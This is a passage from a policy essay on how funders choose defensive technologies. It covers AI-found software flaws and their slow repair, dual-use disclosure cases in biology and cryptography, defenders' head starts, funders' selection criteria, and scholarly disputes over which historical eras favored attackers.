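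The amount of public exploit code, which demonstrates how to use a flaw, is also growing, but its quality varies a lot. The security company VulnCheck collected more than 20,000 public exploits and analyses of flaws in 2025, and had reviewed another 17,800 by mid-August 2026. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that the most common reason VulnCheck's staff reject an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no exploit code. Counting GitHub entries would therefore overstate how much they help attackers.

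### A queue of unrepaired flaws

AI has made flaws much easier to find. By November 13, 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws for the year, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that share, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with about 670 of those recorded in 2025.

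The flaws that AI finds have not been especially useful to attackers so far. In July, VulnCheck put the share exploited in the wild at 1% (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By November, it knew of attacks on only two of 442 publicly recorded flaws that it credits to Anthropic.

Those 442 came largely from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give selected defenders access to its strongest models for finding flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and lists them in a public ledger. At first, the ledger contains only a hash for each flaw, which does not reveal the details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. This lets Anthropic put a finding on record without helping attackers exploit it.

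Repairs have been slow. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger at the start of November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck sells data about flaws, so it has some interest in the argument. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws on its dashboard. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), that figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if the ledger does not mark it as fixed.

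An earlier version of the dashboard, quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, makes it possible to follow Anthropic's count over time:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a patch has doubled, but the number without one has almost tripled. To break even in the earlier flaw-finder calculation, defenders had to repair 75% of the flaws they found. That threshold is not directly comparable with the share patched here, because the calculation assumed that attackers had the same tool and that every report was correct. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without such a check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program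 for transferring data, looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

The queue matters more because some attackers are probably finding the same flaws, as other defenders seem to be. Anthropic's ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates, and VulnCheck found cases in which a patch apparently came out before Anthropic had reported the flaw. In one case, the company AISLE had already found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic.

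AI may eventually clear the queue by writing the patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models available in mid-2026 to repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches passed. Six hard cases are too few to represent ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better, but for now skilled people need to check the patches.

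### Mousepox, bird flu and DNA orders

Scientists have had similar arguments about biology. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse plagues reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, much deadlier. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. They published partly as a warning, and critics feared that somebody would try the same with a human virus. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the warning was useful only if vaccine researchers could respond in ways they weren't already.

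In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. An American advisory board first recommended publishing the conclusions without the details. Supporters of full publication said the details would help health agencies recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing one and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the other. Experts who had read the same manuscript disagreed about whether it would help defenders or attackers.

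Part of the difficulty in 2012 was that nobody had a working system for giving the details only to people who needed them. A study by Microsoft researchers and several partners, published in *Science* in October 2025, used such a system. DNA-synthesis companies use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some of this software missed. They told the software makers and government officials before publishing. After most of the makers updated their software, it caught an average of about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work.

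The researchers published their general findings but put the sensitive data behind managed access. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, checks who is asking for the data and why, and decides who may see them. The fix could spread fairly quickly because a few software makers supply many DNA companies, which is unusual in biology, but it doesn't help with companies that screen no orders. IBBIS could make mistakes, but anyone who wanted to misuse the data would have to get past its checks first.

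### Keeping weaknesses in encryption secret

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected a system in use, so publication gave attackers very little.

Later findings were more sensitive. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and are not publishing their methods.

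Organizations can fix the problem by adopting the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, because the weaknesses do not affect those standards. But adoption will take time. Anthropic and OpenAI have more money and expertise than most organizations, and even they expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. Until the standards are widely adopted, publishing the methods would help attackers more than defenders, who already know which standards to adopt. The two companies found weaknesses independently, though, so others may find them too.

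The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that caution about disclosure is no reason to slow research. Her reasons are that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few AI companies, and that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of people trying to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is also common among cryptographers. The US National Security Agency seems to want more restraint. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

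Goldwasser and the companies agree on quite a lot. She considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, and the companies cite her in support of continued research. But she also credits open inquiry and independent peer review for the strength of cryptography, and outside cryptographers can't review findings that are withheld from them. Giving a few independent cryptographers managed access would partly solve this, though each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

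Funding the move to post-quantum cryptography is easier to justify. The move protects users no matter who finds the weaknesses first, and attackers learn almost nothing from it.

### How much is a head start worth?

Releasing a tool to defenders first is one form of differential access, shaping who can use a technology so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Developers can promote low-risk tools to everyone, give riskier ones only to vetted users, and limit the most dangerous ones to a few defenders.

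In an invented example, a new method reveals 100 flaws in hospital software. Once attackers have the method, each unrepaired flaw costs $100,000 a month. Once defenders have it, they repair half of the remaining flaws each month. If everyone gets the method on the same day, the harm is $10 million in the first month, $5 million in the second and so on, for a total of $20 million. Without the method, attackers would eventually have found some of these flaws and done $8 million of harm.

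| Head start for defenders | Flaws left when attackers get the method | Total harm | Differential defensive benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $20 million | −$12 million |
| 1 month | 50 | $10 million | −$2 million |
| 2 months | 25 | $5 million | +$3 million |
| 3 months | 12.5 | $2.5 million | +$5.5 million |

The same method could therefore rank near the top or bottom of a list, depending on how the developer releases it. A funder may want to make the release plan a condition of the grant for this reason.

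A head start helps less if the method leaks. If attackers have a 20% chance of getting it on the first day, the expected harm with a planned three-month head start is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2.5, or $6 million, and the benefit falls to $2 million. If the chance is above about 31%, the project does more harm than good. The benefit also depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. If they repaired only a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, a three-month head start would prevent 27% of the harm from an immediate release, compared with 87.5% in the example. Head starts are therefore likely to help less in biology and against social manipulation, where fixes spread slowly.

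AI companies already use this approach. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter in August 2026 urging organizations to use the "defenders' window" before AI-assisted attacks become more common. In October, Anthropic reorganized defenders' access to its AI into three tiers, according to Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

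A technology's score also depends on which defenders get it. Giving a flaw-finding tool to a small hospital with nobody to run it would achieve little, but the company that writes the hospital's software could use it to fix flaws for every customer that installs the updates.

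## How do funders choose defensive projects in practice?

Most funders of defensive technology choose in two stages. Senior people pick a few areas, such as clean air or computer security. Staff and advisers then pick projects within those areas, largely based on whether the team seems able to deliver. Several funders publish their criteria, but none of those discussed here publishes an estimate of how much harm each project would prevent after accounting for how attackers would use it.

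### What applicants have to show

The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that backs speculative science, has some of the most explicit rules. In Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), $4.5–5.5 million a year was available in four areas: security, neurotechnology, safe interaction between AI systems, and automated research. Reviewers applied five criteria:

- how far the project would reduce existential risk from AI
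- whether it could make real progress in one to three years
- fit with the four areas
- the team's ability to do the work
- "high-risk, high-reward potential".

At Foresight, in-house reviewers check each proposal's fit, technical advisers comment on those that pass, and some applicants have a 15-minute interview. Foresight doesn't publish how it weights its criteria, although they conflict. A speculative brain implant does well on the last criterion and badly on the second, so reviewers could justify either funding or rejecting it. Foresight's choice of funding areas also settles some disputes before anyone applies. For example, the list includes neurotechnology, although Nielsen's correspondents disagreed about whether brain-computer interfaces are defensive.

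Reviewers for Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed on October 31, 2026, use much the same five criteria and two more. Applicants should use AI in place of a large team, and they must make their code, data and other outputs open source. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. The open-source rule suits Foresight's aim of preventing a few companies from controlling AI, which Buterin shares. But none of the seven criteria covers misuse, so applicants must commit to open release before anyone has to consider whom it would help. The rule also seems to leave no room for giving defenders a head start.

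Entrepreneurs First, a London startup investor, chooses people before there is any technology to rank. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced a small group for future founders of defensive companies, which he would run himself. Members received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea. If Entrepreneurs First then invested, it paid $125,000 for 8% of the company and added $125,000 that would convert to shares later, on terms as good as those of other investors. A description of its *Summer 25 London Program* states that there are no hiring criteria for a founder.

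This is a sensible way to back founders, whose first idea often fails, but it gives little protection against a company that turns out to help attackers. Clifford called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", and one of his examples was missile defense, which is among the hardest of Nielsen's cases to classify. He announced no test for whether attackers could use a company's technology, and no plan to check later whether the companies had prevented any harm. In late 2026, Entrepreneurs First was taking applications for general programs in San Francisco and Bangalore.

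The British government's procedure is much more formal. For the Cabinet Office's *Biosecurity Frontiers* (2026), a competition worth up to £2 million, officials first reject any proposal that fails a pass-or-fail condition, such as finishing within 12 months. Experts from across government, including front-line military commands, then assess desirability, feasibility and viability. A "Decision Conference" makes the final choice based on those assessments, the budget and "wider strategic considerations". Because of these strategic considerations, the project with the best assessment can still lose. Winners have monthly reviews and must give a demonstration at the end.

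When the science ministry DSIT announced another British program, the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, it promised priority for innovations "that would not be realised without this support". Most of the other programs lack this criterion, and it is also missing from IARPA's questions. The fund made grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and has closed, according to a notice from the AI Security Institute (2025).

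### Who asks what attackers would do?

The clearest question about attackers comes from Gitcoin, which funds shared software and other public goods, mainly around Ethereum. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) proposes that reviewers check whether each project's product will work, whether it can pay for itself, and whether it would really be defensive if it succeeded. His example for the last check is a detector of AI-made fake videos that someone repurposes to make better fakes.

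A few paragraphs later, Owocki lists such detectors among the technologies that are "legitimately defensive". Both statements can be true, because whether a detector helps defenders depends on how it is released. Forgers will learn to beat it if they can test their videos against it without limit, but restricting that access makes this much harder. A reviewer who doesn't ask about access could reach either verdict. Owocki gives no scale for rating the answers, and his essay is a plan for a fund that does not exist yet.

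In May 2026, OpenAI launched the *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which gives selected teams free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. The application form has separate sections on biosecurity and access controls. Applicants must also explain why AI is useful for their problem, what success would look like, and what they could do with different levels of funding. The funding question is unusual and valuable because if a team could do 90% of the work for half the money, a reviewer can give the other half to someone else.

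OpenAI does not publish how it weighs the answers. It gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results widely, which could conflict with the access controls. Free use of a model also helps some defenses far more than others. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes one of OpenAI's first partners, which screens orders for synthetic DNA and so has many sequences to analyze. A mask factory would gain much less from the model, even if masks prevented more deaths.

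*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a separate track for red teams. A paid attacker can find problems that a reviewer reading a proposal would miss, but only after ARIA has funded the builders.

### Choosing the area first

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, spends far more on biosecurity than any of these programs. It expected to direct over $100 million in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on May 11, invited applications of at most 500 words. Staff planned to ask the most promising applicants for more detail and investigate them for one to two months. Coefficient especially encouraged applicants who would judge their own success by "a concrete real-world outcome". It publishes no scores and no criterion for attacker use, though attackers would have little use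 for some of what it funds, such as stockpiles of masks.

Its managing director for biosecurity, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, explained the choice of areas in *The Four Pillars*. He thinks that listing the dangerous pathogens and preparing a treatment for each works against natural diseases but fails against a determined enemy, who can pick a pathogen missing from the list or alter one on it. Soviet scientists, for example, worked on a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotics. He therefore looks for constraints that no designer can remove. One is that every pathogen has to get into a body before it can hurt anyone, and the lungs are the hardest route to protect.

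He therefore compares masks. A disposable N95 mask cuts the particles a wearer inhales by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. A powered respirator cuts them by a factor of about 10,000 but costs $600 to $2,500. A reusable rubber respirator cuts them by a factor of at least 100, usually costs less than $50 and works for about six months without new filters. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear respirators that filter air in both directions, the combined reduction is a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000.

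In the worst case, between 12 and 45 million Americans might have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. Respirators for 40 million people would cost $2 billion at $50 each. Snyder-Beattie hopes to buy 30 million for less than $500 million, which requires a price below $17 each. Some overseas manufacturers say they already sell them for less than $5.

This comes closest to the harm formula of anything funders have published. It names the attacker's best response and picks a defense that still works against it. It also sets targets that people can check without waiting for an attack. One target is for any new pathogen to be widely recognized at least a month before most of the world has caught it. Snyder-Beattie estimates that, if cases double every three days, this means recognizing it when about 0.1% of the population is infected. At that rate, half the world would be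 infected after nine more doublings, or 27 days, so the target requires detection slightly earlier than he suggests.

Snyder-Beattie gives no estimate of how much harm each pillar of his plan would prevent. He singles out masks, protected buildings and early detection as "especially neglected and tractable". Neglect is a reasonable stand-in for what would happen without funding, because extra money is more likely to change things where few others are paying. But it doesn't measure the size of the benefit, and an area can also be neglected because it is hopeless. 80,000 Hours reported in an interview with him that his team thinks the whole plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half, but that figure doesn't show whether the next million dollars should go to masks or to detection.

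Coefficient has moved detection down its list. Its 2026 call puts sequencing to catch engineered outbreaks early and microbial forensics outside its core priorities, among areas it is "much less likely to fund". Moulange considers forensics clearly defensive, and the Cabinet Office is interested in it. Coefficient does not say why it ranks this work low. The low rank is a good sign for forensics if Coefficient's staff expect others to pay for the work, but a bad sign if they doubt that it works, so an outside funder would need to know the reason before copying its order.

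The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has funded detection with a $17.2 million grant to SecureBio for an early-warning system. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the foundation's larger program, which was finalizing more than $130 million in grants when he wrote. He explains that it chose biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people because they combine large near-term risks with a chance of immediate impact. In cybersecurity, it plans to concentrate on organizations that can't afford good defenses, since big companies can pay for their own. This fits Murphy and Stone's worry about trailing-edge organizations. Zaremba gives no criteria for choosing between two applicants in the same area.

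| Funder | Published grounds for choosing | Who chooses | Is attacker use a criterion? | Money | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | Seven criteria, no weights | Staff, with technical advisers | No | Usually $30,000–$100,000 | Progress reports |
| Clifford's def/acc group | Talent and interest in defense | Clifford | No | $250,000 per company | None announced |
| Cabinet Office | Desirability, feasibility, viability | Government experts, then a conference | No, but applicants list ethical and legal risks | £100,000–£500,000 each | Monthly reviews, final demonstration |
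| Coefficient Giving | Four categories, real-world outcomes | Staff | None published | Over $100 million in 2026 | None published |
| OpenAI's Rosalind program | Credible, useful and responsible work | OpenAI | The form covers biosecurity | Free use of a model | None published |

### Two policy lists

Think tanks have more time to compare technologies than grant officers do, and they don't have to judge teams. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, interviewed more than 40 experts between November 2024 and April 2025 to find ten technologies for the EU to promote. The interviews produced a long list of technologies in biosecurity, defense, AI and climate security. Researchers then shortened the list by asking whether each technology would bring significant safety benefits, whether it was growing fast enough to drive economic growth, and whether the EU was in a position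 to build it and capture its potential.

For weapons and drones, the researchers talked to Ukrainian soldiers as well as engineers, so some of the advice came from people who use the defenses. But two of the three questions are not about how well a technology protects people. Suppose a stockpile of respirators would prevent €5 billion of expected harm a year, and a new drone detector €1 billion. The respirators could still be ruled out because the market for them is flat. Fast market growth may even be a reason not to fund a technology, because companies are likely to build it without help. CFG's questions suit its purpose, since it wanted technologies that are good for Europe's economy as well as its safety, but its answers are a poor guide for a foundation that only wants to prevent harm.

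RAND's work is closer to a ranking of defenses. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, looked for ways to stop people from making biological weapons with AI. They collected proposals from earlier reports, judged each on feasibility and impact, and recommended seven strategies. The journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), names them:

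- removing dangerous knowledge from AI models
- filtering what goes into and comes out of biological design tools
- AI agents that work on biosecurity
- rewards for people who report safety flaws
- enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment
- better disease surveillance and tracing of attacks
- checking records of how somebody designed a DNA sequence before making it.

Most of these options make an attack harder to prepare. Surveillance and tracing are the main ones that would help once a disease was spreading, and the list omits masks and clean air, which Coefficient puts first. The two lists differ mostly because Dettman and colleagues organized their options around the steps in making a weapon, while Snyder-Beattie asked what to do if prevention fails. Both lists could be right, so neither gives much help to a funder choosing between a filter for AI models and an air filter.

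In August 2026 another RAND team published nine measures covering access to information, access to materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. The team counts preparation for outbreaks as deterrence, since an attack is less attractive if it will probably fail. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". She also wants to limit the burden on legitimate scientists by giving them access to the most dangerous data.

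None of these funders publishes a ranking of projects by differential defensive benefit, though staff may make such estimates privately. They choose mainly by team quality, feasibility, neglect and, for Europe, economic growth. Different organizations ask four questions relevant to such a ranking, and one funder could ask them all. Owocki asks about attackers, the AI Security Institute asked what would happen without the money, Snyder-Beattie considers costs and coverage, and OpenAI asks what a smaller grant would achieve.

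### The case for judgment

Funders have good reasons not to turn those answers into a score. A careful estimate can cost almost as much as the project. If nine experts each spend two days on a proposal at $1,000 a day, the review costs $18,000, which is too much for a $30,000 grant but trivial for a $17 million one. Small teams also change their plans, so a precise score for the original plan may soon be out of date. And once applicants know the formula, they will write whatever earns points.

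The benefits of the projects a funder buys can also overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that masks would stop 60% of the harm from an outbreak, clean air 50% and early warning 40%, and that each stops the same share of whatever harm the others leave. Masks and clean air together leave 20% of the harm, and adding early warning leaves 12%. Early warning therefore reduces the harm by 40 percentage points on its own, but by only 8 when added to the other two.

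One defense can also make another more valuable. Snyder-Beattie notes that masks help only if people take the threat seriously enough to wear them. If nobody would put one on without a warning, early warning is much more useful to a country with a stockpile of masks than to one without. He also thinks protected buildings would be of little use in the worst scenarios unless some people had masks to go out for food. Guerra's layers follow the same logic, as does funding several teams whose defenses would fail for different reasons.

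Investors use a different portfolio argument, which Foresight's fifth criterion echoes. If a funder makes ten grants of $100,000, and nine fail but one prevents $20 million of harm, the funder has prevented $20 of harm per dollar without having to pick the winner in advance. But this works only if a failure loses no more than its grant. If one of the nine failures helps attackers do $30 million of damage, the ten grants have caused $10 million of net harm, in addition to the $1 million they cost. Unlike a venture investor, a funder trying to protect strangers can't ignore losses that fall on them. So the more speculative the portfolio, the more it needs a check for attacker use, which can be a simple yes or no, before any money goes out.

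Having many funders protects against mistakes less than it seems to, because they draw on the same few people. Jason Matheny, who wrote IARPA's questions and later ran RAND, also agreed to take part in Clifford's program. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs a biosecurity accelerator with Coefficient's support, cites a count of fewer than 200 people worldwide working full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. If most of these people share a mistaken belief, funders who consult them separately will all make the same mistake.

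### Getting the tool to defenders

Moulange divides defensive work into three steps: pick an area that matters, develop the technologies in it that favor defense, and make defenders measurably better at their jobs. He argues that a tool is not itself a defense, and that projects most often fail at the third step, which people skip. He thinks the attention paid to choosing projects misses this.

Besides checking demand and measuring uplift, he advises developers to give the intended users prototypes early, so that they can learn to use the tool and point out its faults. A company has to listen to its users because customers pay only for what works, whereas academics with a grant may put the code online and move on to other work. Foresight's open-source rule ensures that the code is available, but a hospital or public laboratory still needs someone to install it.

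Moulange would like more start-ups for this reason, but he knows markets neglect some defenses. GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then more or less shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Some defenders work on secret projects and can't shop around. Others had worse AI than the public. Academics he knew went without reasoning models for months because they weren't on the paid plans, and colleagues working on pandemic preparedness had no special access from any major AI company.

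How widely defenders use a tool can change its rank. Suppose tool A would prevent $100 million of harm a year if every defender used it, but only 5% do, while tool B would prevent $20 million and 60% use it. If the benefit rises in proportion to use, tool A prevents $5 million a year and tool B prevents $12 million. Raising the use of tool A from 5% to 20% would prevent another $15 million, which is more than tool B prevents now. The best grant might therefore pay for trainers and technicians, which a list of technologies would not include.

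Some funders have started to pay for getting defensive tools into use. The Cabinet Office gives each winner a manager whose job includes getting the result into use. OpenAI's biodefense program, launched after Moulange wrote, gives model access to some of the people he had in mind, including a national laboratory and a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidized access to its cyber tools, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Part of that is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so the cost to the company may be well below $1 billion. Still, small water companies need training and support most, and few grant programs offer them.

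Delivering a technology widely can't make up for choosing the wrong one, though. Each new user of a protein-design tool adds another place someone could steal it from, and Moulange himself puts choosing a technology before spreading it. His argument is strongest for tools that attackers gain little from, such as those that translate software into memory-safe code. For these, a funder could safely spend less on comparing candidates and more on helping organizations switch.

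## Do scholars agree on which past eras favored attackers?

A funder who doubts a ranking method could try it on old technologies, if someone knows which side those technologies helped. Political scientists have argued about this for decades while testing offense-defense theory, which holds that war is more likely when conquest is easy. To test it, they have to code each past period as favoring attackers or defenders. If they still can't agree when they know what the weapons were, how the battles went and who won, there are no settled answers for checking a ranking made in advance.

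In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy reviewed how other writers had classified several centuries of military history and found that their classifications often conflicted, partly because they meant different things by the offense-defense balance. Some meant how easily a state can conquer territory, and others meant the character of the weapons, the resources an attacker needs, or the reward for striking first. These definitions can give opposite answers for the same weapon. A missile that can destroy enemy missiles in their silos rewards whoever fires first, but it doesn't help anybody occupy territory. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical or historical analysis.

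Lynn-Jones (2001) wrote in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* that supporters of offense-defense theory treated it as well established, while critics seemed surprised that it had any supporters left. Supporters and critics met at a Harvard conference in 2000, where Dan Reiter argued that it was time to give the theory up. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, found the debate still at an impasse.

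### Three codings of the same two centuries

Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) gives the most detailed coding by a supporter. He counts almost everything that makes conquest easier or harder, including weapons, military doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments, and alliances. For the European great powers, he codes military and diplomatic factors, first separately and then together, as well as what leaders believed. An asterisk marks the periods where his codings conflict.

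| Period | Military factors favored | Military and diplomatic factors together favored | Leaders thought the two together favored | Warfare among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792* | Defenders | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71* | Neither clearly | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
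| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918* | Defenders | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Three of the eight periods are classified differently depending on the definition. Between 1856 and 1871, mass armies helped attackers, while deadlier rifles and railroads helped defenders. But Britain had turned isolationist, and Russia had lost interest in keeping the western powers in balance. France, Sardinia and Prussia could therefore attack their neighbors with little outside interference, and Van Evera codes the whole period as favoring attackers. Because that coding depends on diplomacy, it is poor evidence about the effects of rifles or railroads.

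Even the labels for periods without an asterisk may not be judgments about technology. Attackers did well after 1792 mainly because revolutionary France could raise a huge and loyal army. Its soldiers could look for food without deserting, and there were enough of them to march past border forts without stopping to besiege each one. A funder could learn something about recruitment from this period, but very little about whether muskets helped attackers or defenders.

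The dates are also somewhat imprecise. The table puts the 1920s in a period that favored attackers, but elsewhere in the article Van Evera puts them in a period when conquest was hard. The dates may just be rounded, since tanks improved gradually, but an evaluator testing a ranking of 1920s weapons would need to know which label to use.

Van Evera's codings fit the theory well. The amount of warfare was medium or high whenever leaders thought attackers had the advantage, and low whenever they thought defenders did. If the periods are instead coded by which side actually had the advantage, 1890–1918 is the only clear exception. But Van Evera calls the codings his own estimates, and he made them knowing when the wars had happened. With only eight periods, changing one or two labels would noticeably weaken the fit.

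Van Evera's ratings of past eras on military factors alone are discouraging for anyone who wants to rank technologies in advance. Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defense was stronger match these ratings in all four periods up to 1871 and in none of the four since. In the late 1930s, for example, German leaders recognized how strong attack had become, while leaders of the other great powers thought defense was dominant. Van Evera finds, though, that leaders generally exaggerated the strength of attack. When France, Austria and Prussia went to war in 1792, all three thought their opponents were close to collapse.

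### Where the disagreements come from

Many disputes are about which factors to count. Blagden's reasons for keeping the definition narrow come mainly from Keir Lieber, who tested a version of the theory that counts only technology. Technology is the one factor common to every version of the theory, and it can affect all countries, whereas a mountain range affects only its neighbors. A theory that allows any factor is also almost impossible to refute. Lynn-Jones reports a similar complaint about Van Evera's broad definition. If the balance means how feasible conquest is, the prediction that war is more likely when conquest is easy is nearly true by definition.

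A funder comparing technologies needs the narrow version, but it is hard to apply. Its usual rule is that mobility helps attackers, who have to travel, while firepower helps defenders, who have to repel them. Railroads greatly increased mobility, yet Van Evera thinks they helped defenders. Defenders could use their own lines to rush troops to a threatened point, but invaders could not do the same because countries used different track widths and retreating armies tore up the rails. He even puts cavalry on the defenders' side, because small forces of expensive horsemen could not easily get past fortifications.

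Lieber examined railroads, rifles and artillery, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and Lynn-Jones lists him among the critics who concluded that the theory fails when tested. The dispute about the mobility rule matters most for checklists, because the rule was reasonable and specialists used it for years, yet it seems to give the wrong answer for one of the most important technologies of the nineteenth century.

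Scholars also disagree because they code different levels of fighting. Van Evera codes the strategic level, the taking and holding of territory, while another scholar might code who wins at the point of attack. In March 1918 the German army broke through the British lines and advanced about 40 miles, but Germany still lost the war that year. Scholars could count the attack as a success or a failure, depending on whether they study tactics or strategy.

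Scholars can also agree on every fact and still use opposite labels. Suppose attackers usually need three times the defender's strength, but in one era they need only double. Attack is easier than usual in that era but still harder than defense. Van Evera would call the era "offense dominant" because he uses the term for times when conquest is easier than usual. He defines it that way because he thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense.

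Lynn-Jones proposes that scholars stop looking for a single offense-defense balance, since the world, a region and a pair of countries may each have a different one. This is sensible and agrees with the earlier advice to name the attacker, the defender and the goal. It also means that a label for a whole era averages over many conflicts, some of which may have favored the other side.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

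Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, who proposed the compound balance described earlier, argued in 1998 that scholars can measure it. They defined it as a ratio of costs for a particular pair of countries, and assumed that both sides use their forces as well as they can, so as not to confuse the effects of weapons with those of a general's mistakes. Analysts already make similar estimates in net assessment, when they work out how a possible war would go. Glaser and Kaufmann thought rough answers would often be good enough.

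Critics quoted by Lynn-Jones reply that this definition leaves out how the two sides' choices affect each other and confuses the offense-defense balance with power and skill. Stephen Biddle goes further and argues that force employment, the way armies use what they have, usually matters more than technology. Although World War I is famous for favoring defenders, German soldiers broke through in March 1918, advancing in small groups, using cover and coordinating closely with their artillery. In July 1944, British forces failed to break through deep German defenses near Caen despite having plenty of tanks and aircraft, which supposedly favored attackers.

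Biddle's cases are strong evidence against labeling an era by its weapons, but weaker evidence against comparing technologies, because an evaluator can hold the tactics fixed and ask what a tank adds. But choosing those tactics in advance is difficult. Van Evera himself says that the doctrine of blitzkrieg made armored vehicles an offensive weapon in 1939–45.

Even with better data, scholars would have to choose a measure. Blagden mentions two, attacker casualties per defender lost and attacker casualties per unit of territory taken. Suppose attackers in one war lose three soldiers for every defender lost and 100 for every square mile taken. In another war, they lose two for every defender lost but 1,000 for every square mile. The first war was better for attackers if their goal was land, and the second was better if their goal was to wear down the other army.

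### What the statistical tests found

Several scholars have compared the offense-defense balance with records of wars. Karen Ruth Adams (2003/04) treated deterrence as separate from attack and defense, which changes the label for the nuclear age, an era Van Evera codes as favoring defenders. Nuclear weapons can discourage an invasion by making it disastrous for the invader, but they can't block an army as a fortress does. The other tests are Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1995), Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney's *Offense-Defense Theory* (2005), and Nilsson's *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma* (2012).

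| Study | Approach to the balance | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Evera | Broad, with facts and beliefs coded separately | Europe and the United States since 1789, and ancient China | Supports the theory, especially for beliefs |
| Adams | Attack, defense and deterrence as separate categories | Attacks and conquests since 1800 | Supports the theory |
| Fearon | Compares the balance with the record of war | European wars since 1648 | The theory fails the test, according to Lynn-Jones |
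| Gortzak and colleagues | One balance for the whole international system | Wars and lesser military disputes | Casts doubt on the theory |
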